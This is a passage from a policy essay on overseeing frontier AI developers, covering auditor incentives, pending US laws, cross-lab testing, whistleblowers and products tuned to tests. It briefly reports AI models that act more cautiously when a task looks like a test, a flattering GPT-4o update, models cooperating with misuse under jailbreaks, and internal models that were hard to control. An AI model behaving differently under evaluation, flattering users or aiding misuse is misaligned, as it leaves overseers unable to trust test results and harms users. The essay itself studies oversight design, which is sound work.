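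Legislators, AI companies and campaigners have all called for outside assessments of AI, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). They do not all mean the same thing by an audit, which could be two weeks of tests on one model or a continuing investigation of a whole company.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the organization, including those from models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers.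 AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 would monitor the company continuously and be able to rule out any significant deception.

The levels would help a regulator interpret an audit report, because a finding of no problems means little if the auditor relied on the company's own test logs. But they mainly measure how much the auditor takes on trust, so a developer could hire a friendly auditor, give it excellent access, and still receive a flattering AAL-2 report. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

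### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to qualify. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

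These conditions prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace an auditor who finds problems. Even with a fixed fee, then, an auditor's chance of being hired again next year can depend on the result. Gujarat's old system at least had a three-year limit per auditor. Illinois has no such limit, and it does not license auditors or repeat any of their work. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of these so far.

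The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, explain any significant departures, and assess the company's internal controls. That section requires a developer to follow its own safety framework and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a diligent auditor would compare the company's public claims with its internal records. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a disaster.

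The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask to see the report, the law still lets the developer redact it, for example to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The attorney general might be able to get the full version in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

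A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A thorough audit could cost more. For a well-known company, the embarrassment of openly defying the law is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois was asking private companies to make highly subjective safety judgements without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. The complaint is fair for AI auditing in general, but weaker against this law, under which auditors mostly check whether a developer did what it had promised. It is stronger against a bill in Congress.

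### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July with sponsors from both parties. The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check compliance with their own frameworks, on terms close to those in Illinois. Very large developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years, would also have to retain an *independent verification organization* licensed by the Commerce Department.

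A verifier would decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no established method for making this comparison, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

The bill handles who checks the auditor and who gets the report much better than Illinois does. The verifier would report at least every six months and send its full findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access. Officials could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings.

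They would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives a verifier a reason to report weaknesses that a client would rather ignore. However, it may also list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

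The developer would still choose and presumably pay its verifier, and nothing in the bill stops it from moving to a more lenient one. The Commerce Department must ensure that verifiers are independent of the AI industry, but a verifier that works only for frontier developers gets most of its income from that industry. If it has three equally valuable clients, the calculation above implies that officials would need to recheck more than a third of its reports. That seems practical, since five very large developers would produce at least ten reports a year and the government would have to recheck about four.

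A small amendment would remove much of the problem by having the department assign verifiers from its list of licence holders and pay them from a fee on developers. Developers could be allowed to reject an assigned verifier for a stated reason, such as a lack of the right expertise.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection is sensible, because few organizations would take the job if one mistake could expose them to a billion-dollar claim. But victims' lawyers are among the few people with a strong reason to find out later whether a verifier did its work, and the bill would remove that reason in most cases. The threat of losing a licence would then have to provide most of the deterrence.

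OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the measure a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House.

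### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

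*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor might therefore start work before the company has settled what it will be audited against. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

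The accord creates no legal duty, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord could still produce useful information sooner than either law, because Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. A board committee that learns of a serious weakness has its own reasons to act, including the risk of later lawsuits. But a regulator would learn of the weakness only if the company chose to disclose it.

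| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Unannounced backchecks of 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Nobody regularly | The developer, then a redacted copy for the state and the public |
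| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The Commerce Department | The government and the developer at the same time |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody specified | A committee of the company's board |

None of the AI arrangements takes the choice of auditor away from the company, which is the change that Gujarat made first.

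### Licensed regulators that compete

The federal verifiers resemble an older proposal. In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested *regulatory markets*, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. They could keep pace with the technology more easily than an agency that takes years to write a rule. But they might also compete on leniency, so the government has to be able to recognize a bad regulator and remove its licence.

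California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have made such a scheme voluntary. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used a certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. In the release example, a certificate would be worth most to developers of unsafe models. A safe model causes no harm, so a certificate saves its developer little beyond legal fees. Without a certificate, full liability would deter the developer of an unsafe model from releasing it. If the certificate gave a complete defence, that developer would gain $100 million from having one and would be willing to pay a lenient certifier almost that much.

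Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol on a public register where people could report misconduct. This would have been an easy way to collect complaints, but it could not have revealed errors that nobody outside the audit had noticed. Neither bill passed in 2025.

### An industry body

AI companies could also check each other. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Mascellino. The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and rate each plant. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

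Nuclear companies had unusual reasons to be strict with each other. Another accident anywhere might have closed every plant. Most of the companies sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share methods without helping a competitor. They also had the backing of a government regulator that could shut a plant down. Frontier developers share the fear of a disaster that discredits everyone, but they compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one developer would learn another's valuable secrets.

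### Public evaluators

A government can also employ the evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center's staff do not lose their income if they report a bad result and, unlike a private auditor, they can use classified knowledge about weapons.

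Public evaluators have other weaknesses. Like private assessors, they need developers' cooperation when testing is voluntary. A government may also want its own country's companies to win, or its armed forces may depend on their models. Outsiders also need to know what the evaluators tested. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the administration planned to reveal its framework for vetting frontier models only to selected companies. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers cannot train on them, but that does not justify hiding the general method or the standard for passing.

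### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that must pay if a disaster happens has a reason to do its own inspections. American boiler insurers did this in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it covered because explosions cost it money.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and others have proposed compulsory liability insurance for AI, to cover damages that the developer could not pay itself. Suppose the law requires developers in the release example to carry $300 million of coverage. An insurer that cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones has to charge at least 0.2 × 300 = $60 million. Both types of developer would pay, because release is worth $100 million to them.

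A rival insurer that spends $5 million on a reliable test can cover safe models for little more than that, and will win all of their developers as customers. The first insurer is left with unsafe models, for which it has to charge $300 million, so their developers decide not to release them. Competition pushes insurers towards better tests here because they pay for their own mistakes, whereas it can push auditors towards leniency.

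Relying on insurers as auditors works only for harms that an insurer can survive. If the potential loss is $300 billion, an insurer with $10 billion has no more reason than a small developer to worry about the other $290 billion. When the United States began licensing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million of public money on top. Insurers learned about boilers from thousands of explosions, but they have no similar record of AI catastrophes, so a low premium could reflect either good safeguards or an optimistic guess.

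Insurance is better suited to smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. Inspections for such harms might reveal careless management that also matters for larger risks, but a model can be reliable in ordinary use and still help an expert build a weapon.

### Scarce experts, secrets and ties

All these designs need people who can draw out a model's abilities and recognize a weak test. Many such people work for frontier developers, which can pay more than an auditor or a government. The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for this, since very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for new work. But the requirement would never take effect if no one qualified for a license.

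Strict rules on independence make the shortage of auditors worse. A rule that made former developer staff wait two years before auditing the industry would exclude some of the people who know best where to look. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing their former employer, or let them advise on an audit without signing it.

Secrecy makes auditors harder to check. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require them to work on the company's premises. These precautions are reasonable when thieves or foreign governments would like to steal a model's files, but an auditor may leave with little to support its conclusions, so nobody could later establish whether it had done the work. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and licensed verifiers to keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years. Officials could then repeat an assessment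 without making the material public.

Evaluators can have ties to developers that a ban on financial interests would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has coauthors from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, organizations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and could gain work if audits became compulsory. Brundage used to work at OpenAI. These ties do not make the proposals wrong, and it would be hard to write a competent paper on the subject without such people. But a legislature should also hear from experts who would not compete for audit contracts.

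Even an evaluator that refuses fees may accept free use of a model or early access to the next one, and may then hesitate to criticize a company that could withdraw these favours. They are harder to value than a payment, and it is unclear whether Illinois counts them as a financial interest.

Late disclosure can damage trust in good work too. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the project. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, and Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI to check for this, but readers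 of the first announcement could not take any of this into account.

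## Checking one informant against another

A regulator that cannot check a fact can ask the firm's rivals, critics and employees, who may already know what an outside auditor would have to learn, and compare their answers. The comparison is informative only if they have different reasons to speak and have not agreed on a story.

### Rival firms as a yardstick

Regulators have compared rival firms mainly to estimate costs, as Ofgem did with gas distributors. The theory comes from Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He proposed tying the price a regulated firm receives to the costs of identical firms, and showed that each firm would then choose the efficient amount of cost-cutting.

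Suppose three identical water companies each spend £100 million a year but could operate on £90 million. Under cost-of-service regulation, a company that saved £10 million would lose £10 million of revenue. Under *yardstick competition*, the regulator pays each company the average cost of the other two. If one company cuts its costs and the others don't, it collects £100 million and keeps £10 million. If the others cut theirs and it doesn't, it collects £90 million and loses £10 million. Each company is therefore £10 million better off cutting its costs, whatever the others do, so all three cut, and customers pay each company £90 million.

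A company gains nothing by inflating its accounts, because its report affects only its rivals' revenue. This also makes collusion stable. In an ordinary cartel, a member can profit by secretly undercutting the rest. But if the three water companies agree to each add £10 million of invented costs to their accounts, each collects an extra £10 million, and a company that goes back to honest accounts earns no more by doing so. The regulator therefore still needs accountants who can spot invented costs.

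Some firms also have higher unavoidable costs than others. A company with old pipes under a hilly city might be unable to get its costs below £105 million, and a payment of £90 million would ruin it. Shleifer extends the scheme to account for differences that the regulator can observe, and points to a close parallel in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis. But hospitals record the diagnosis themselves, and the economist Leemore Dafny found in 2005 that they moved patients into the categories whose payments had risen most. An adjustment that relies on the firm's own description gives the firm something new to misreport.

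### Betting on a neighbour's answer

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied bidders who know things about each other that the seller does not. They found conditions under which the seller can earn as much on average as it would with full information by adding lotteries, which are in effect side bets on what the other bidders will report.

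In the section on menus, a utility with a unit cost of £20 could make £1,200 million by claiming £40. Now suppose there is a similar utility in the next region, and the two have the same unit cost 80% of the time. A firm that reports a high cost must accept a bet. It wins £400 million if its neighbour also reports a high cost and pays £1,600 million if its neighbour reports a low one. If the neighbour is honest, the bet is worth, in millions of pounds:

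- to a firm with high costs, 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 1,600 = 0;
- to a low-cost firm that lies, 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 1,600 = −1,200.

The bet costs an honest firm nothing on average and eliminates all the profit from lying, so the regulator can set each price equal to cost and leave no information rent.

The honest high-cost firm loses £1,600 million one time in five. If the two firms' costs matched only 55% of the time, the bet would need a prize of £5,400 million and a loss of £6,600 million. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier finding that the result fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability. For example, if the utility could lose only £400 million, the regulator would have to shrink the bet to a quarter of its size, and the smaller bet would remove £300 million of the £1,200 million rent.

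The bet also rewards the firms when both lie. If both utilities have low costs and both report high ones, each makes £1,200 million from the price and another £400 million from the bet. They don't need to conspire, because a firm that expects its neighbour to claim high costs does best by doing the same. In a doctoral dissertation on auctions, Larionov describes collusion as an important concern when the same bidders meet regularly, especially if there are few of them. There are few frontier AI developers, and they deal with each other constantly.

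AI regulators are unlikely to demand billion-pound bets, but they can compare developers' reports at little expense. Frontier developers use similar methods and data, so their models probably acquire dangerous abilities at similar times. If four developers report that their newest models can help a novice plan a cyberattack, and a fifth reports that its equally capable model cannot, the regulator has reason to read the fifth developer's elicitation log first. The comparison fails if all five made the same half-hearted effort, because their low scores would agree.

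Checking one developer's answers against another's becomes less useful as developers coordinate. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Two senators have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats such as loss of control. Sharing warnings could prevent accidents, so forbidding it would be a mistake. But if companies agree on which tests to run and how to describe the results, a regulator has fewer independent answers to compare. A regulator could limit this problem by collecting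 each developer's results before the developers show them to each other.

### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that ordinary customers use, with some external safeguards relaxed. The Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

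Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had identified areas for improvement but said these largely matched its own research priorities.

A rival's test has its own biases. OpenAI's testers had developed one set of prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then reused them on Claude, so Claude's good score was partly to be expected. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models scored below o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its grading software, which brought them level. A regulator that had seen only the raw scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 did better. Both companies also tested models already on sale, too late to affect the decision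 to release them.

The two companies discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the proposed agreement would have been legally binding and neither company would have kept the other's data, but it again excluded unreleased models. The companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons after it reached the contract stage (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

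Ehsan suggests two reasons a developer might not want a rival to test its model. The rival could use the answers it collects to train a cheaper imitation, and its written warning would be powerful evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk proposed in July that rival developers review each other's models before release. Musk has said that the liability for ignoring such a warning "would be enormous". That liability is a large part of the appeal for a regulator, because it makes a known danger expensive to ignore, but it also gives developers a reason not to volunteer.

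If cross-testing became compulsory, a developer might go easy on a rival that was about to test the developer's own model. The regulator could reduce this risk by making sure that no two companies test each other. A developer might also exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor's launch, a risk the regulator could reduce by accepting only attacks that someone else can repeat.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

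A competitor that wants to delay a launch is biased, but its bias can be useful if someone equally motivated argues the other side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may discover more information than a single neutral investigator would.

Suppose a regulator can loosen the restrictions on a model, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for loosening, for tightening or for both. Looking for either kind costs $1 million and succeeds 40% of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the regulator leaves the restrictions alone. The regulator cannot see how hard anyone looked, so it pays a bonus that depends on its final decision.

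A single investigator gets the bonus whenever the restrictions change. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of a change. Searching both sides raises it only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because evidence from one side cancels evidence from the other. The second search costs $1 million and adds only 8 percentage points, so the regulator has to offer a bonus of $12.5 million to make it worthwhile. The regulator then pays an average of $6 million for $2 million of work. An investigator who found both pieces of evidence would also be tempted to hide one.

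A regulator using two advocates pays one a bonus if it loosens the restrictions and the other if it tightens them. Each advocate earns the bonus when it finds something and its opponent does not, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about $4.2 million is enough to persuade each advocate to search, and the regulator pays an average of $2 million in total. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus would persuade a lone investigator to do both searches.

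*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, even when contracts can pay the investigator for evidence instead of for the decision.

Many US states use an advocate of this kind in utility regulation. A public office represents customers when a utility asks to raise prices, and it can demand the utility's documents. An AI regulator could fund a team to argue against a model's release. The team would need roughly the same access to the model as the developer's testers, because without it the team would have little chance of finding what the developer hides.

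Opposed advocates also share an interest in hiding some information. If two developers argued against each other before a regulator, both might keep quiet about an attack that worked on every company's models, since revealing it could bring restrictions on both. An academic team or a customer group would have less reason to stay silent.

### Employees who know

Suppose 30 employees know that a safety report is false, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. At that probability, a fine of about $67 million is enough to deter the lie worth $100 million in the earlier example, if the tip comes before release and an investigation confirms it.

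However, the employees rarely decide independently, because they have usually signed the same confidentiality agreement and all saw what happened to the last person who complained.

| Situation | Chance that someone speaks |
|---|---|
| 30 employees know, and each independently has a 3% chance of speaking | 60% |
| The company tells only five employees | 14% |
| Fear cuts each of the 30 employees' chances to 0.5% | 14% |
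| In nine companies out of ten nobody dares to speak; in the tenth, each of the 30 has a 30% chance | 10% |

In the last row, an employee picked at random still has a 3% chance of speaking up, but the employees willing to do so all work at the same companies, where one would have been enough. The fine needed to deter the lie therefore rises to $900 million.

Tips also help when random audits are hard to promise. Suppose 20% of "safe" reports are false, 60% of false reports produce a tip, and 5% of honest reports produce a mistaken tip. The regulator then gets tips on 16% of reports, and three-quarters of those reports are false. An audit that will probably find something is easy to justify to a finance ministry, so firms have good reason to expect it.

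### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, in 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because some probably tipped off a journalist in secret. The percentages also leave out frauds that were never exposed, which nobody can count.

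Of the employees who spoke out and gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 made any difference.

Money did seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million. Such claims are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds and 14% of frauds in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences between industries, though a comparison of industries cannot establish the cause.

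In 2010, Congress created a similar scheme for violations of securities law. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and people can report anonymously through a lawyer. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. Rewards also attract poor tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

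A similar reward would be a weak incentive under California's AI law. Thirty percent of the law's maximum fine of $1 million is $300,000, much less than many AI researchers own in company shares. The SEC's scheme could offer more if a developer misled its investors about safety. That route became more relevant when Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

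### Protection for AI employees

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

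California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. If six of the 30 employees in the example have such jobs and the others stay silent, the chance that someone speaks falls to 17%. The narrow definition matters less when a developer files a false safety report, because a general California law already protects employees who report illegal conduct.

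New York's general labour law is broader. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and it applies to substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if no law has been broken.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but she cannot count on a European court to reinstate her if her employer fires her for it.

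Members of both houses of Congress have proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers, but it has not passed. A Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Employees in California could then lose SB 53's whistleblower protections unless the final text preserves or replaces them.

Even under a good law, an employee still has to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that the firing was retaliation, and her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions.

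### The departures of 2026

Some safety staff have warned the public as they left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

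*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

People who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning probably believe it. But a regulator cannot audit the claim that a company is irresponsible or that its culture is broken. The regulator would learn more by asking someone in Robinson's position, in private, whether the company had left any results out of its reports.

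Employees can also alert regulators to information they would not have known to request. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An agency that knew only about released models would have had no reason to request those test results.

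Employees cannot give a regulator the results of a test that nobody ran. For example, the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, could have reported only an impression, because the company had no launch test for flattery. An employee can tell a regulator that managers cancelled a test, and perhaps why, but the regulator has to get someone to run the test to learn what it would have found.

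## Products and reports that are adjusted to the test

Running a missing test helps a regulator only if the product behaves in the test as it does in use. Someone can adjust a product to the test while every figure in the firm's report is accurate and every record behind it is genuine. An auditor who compares the report with the records will then find nothing wrong. Backchecks like those in Gujarat may also miss the problem, because a product that detects test conditions will pass the repeat test too. Entry fees and deposits reward firms for passing, regardless of how the product passed.

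Some firms adjust their products to a test in order to deceive. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Other adjustments are lawful, as when a city knows which day its air will be measured and urges people to drive less that day. An AI model may also act more cautiously when a task looks like a test, although nobody designed it to. Penalties can deter fraud, but lawful adjustments call for a better rule, and a developer cannot report behaviour it has not noticed.

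### Volkswagen

Regulators used to measure car exhaust only in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The fixed sequence lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed and steering position to tell when a diesel car was on the rollers. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

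The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on California roads with portable equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports the results without naming the cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two dirtiest as Volkswagens.

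| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the US limit | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Third car | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

Per kilometre, the first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

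The road tests revealed the gap but not the reason for it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted far too much. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the gap. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what the cars' software did. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

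The boundary between fraud and lawful tuning was less clear in Europe. ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before road testing began there in 2017. It found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, and judged that these likely indicated a prohibited device. Carmakers relied on a legal exception that let them reduce pollution controls to protect the engine. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2020 that preventing ordinary wear and clogging did not justify using that exception. Regulators could start road testing before the ruling because an inspector can measure a car's emissions without knowing why they are high.

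### Cleaner air one day in six

The EPA uses readings at fixed sites to judge whether US counties meet its limits on airborne particles. To save money, it lets many sites take a reading only one day in six, and it publishes the dates for the whole year in advance.

Satellites can estimate particle pollution on the other five days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used these estimates to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 such sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean. There was no gap around sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared where a site closed. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the monitoring schedule.

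A small difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days can determine whether a county passes. The annual limit for fine particles was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If the air were 7% dirtier on unmonitored days throughout the year, a county with a true average of 15.8 would record about 14.9 and pass.

Zou found evidence that local governments were partly responsible. They were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day with a scheduled reading. The schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap. The warnings are legal, and even useful, since the air really is cleaner that day, but the reading, though correct, is not representative of days without one.

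Local officials can also affect which readings are taken. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose missing data suggested strategic shutdowns.

More frequent readings would be an easy remedy. At sites that took readings one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found signs of gaming at some of them. Daily readings cost about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so switching all the sites with less frequent readings to daily ones would have cost about $12 million a year. Random dates might have been cheaper, but the EPA had chosen a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

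### Banks that grade their own loans

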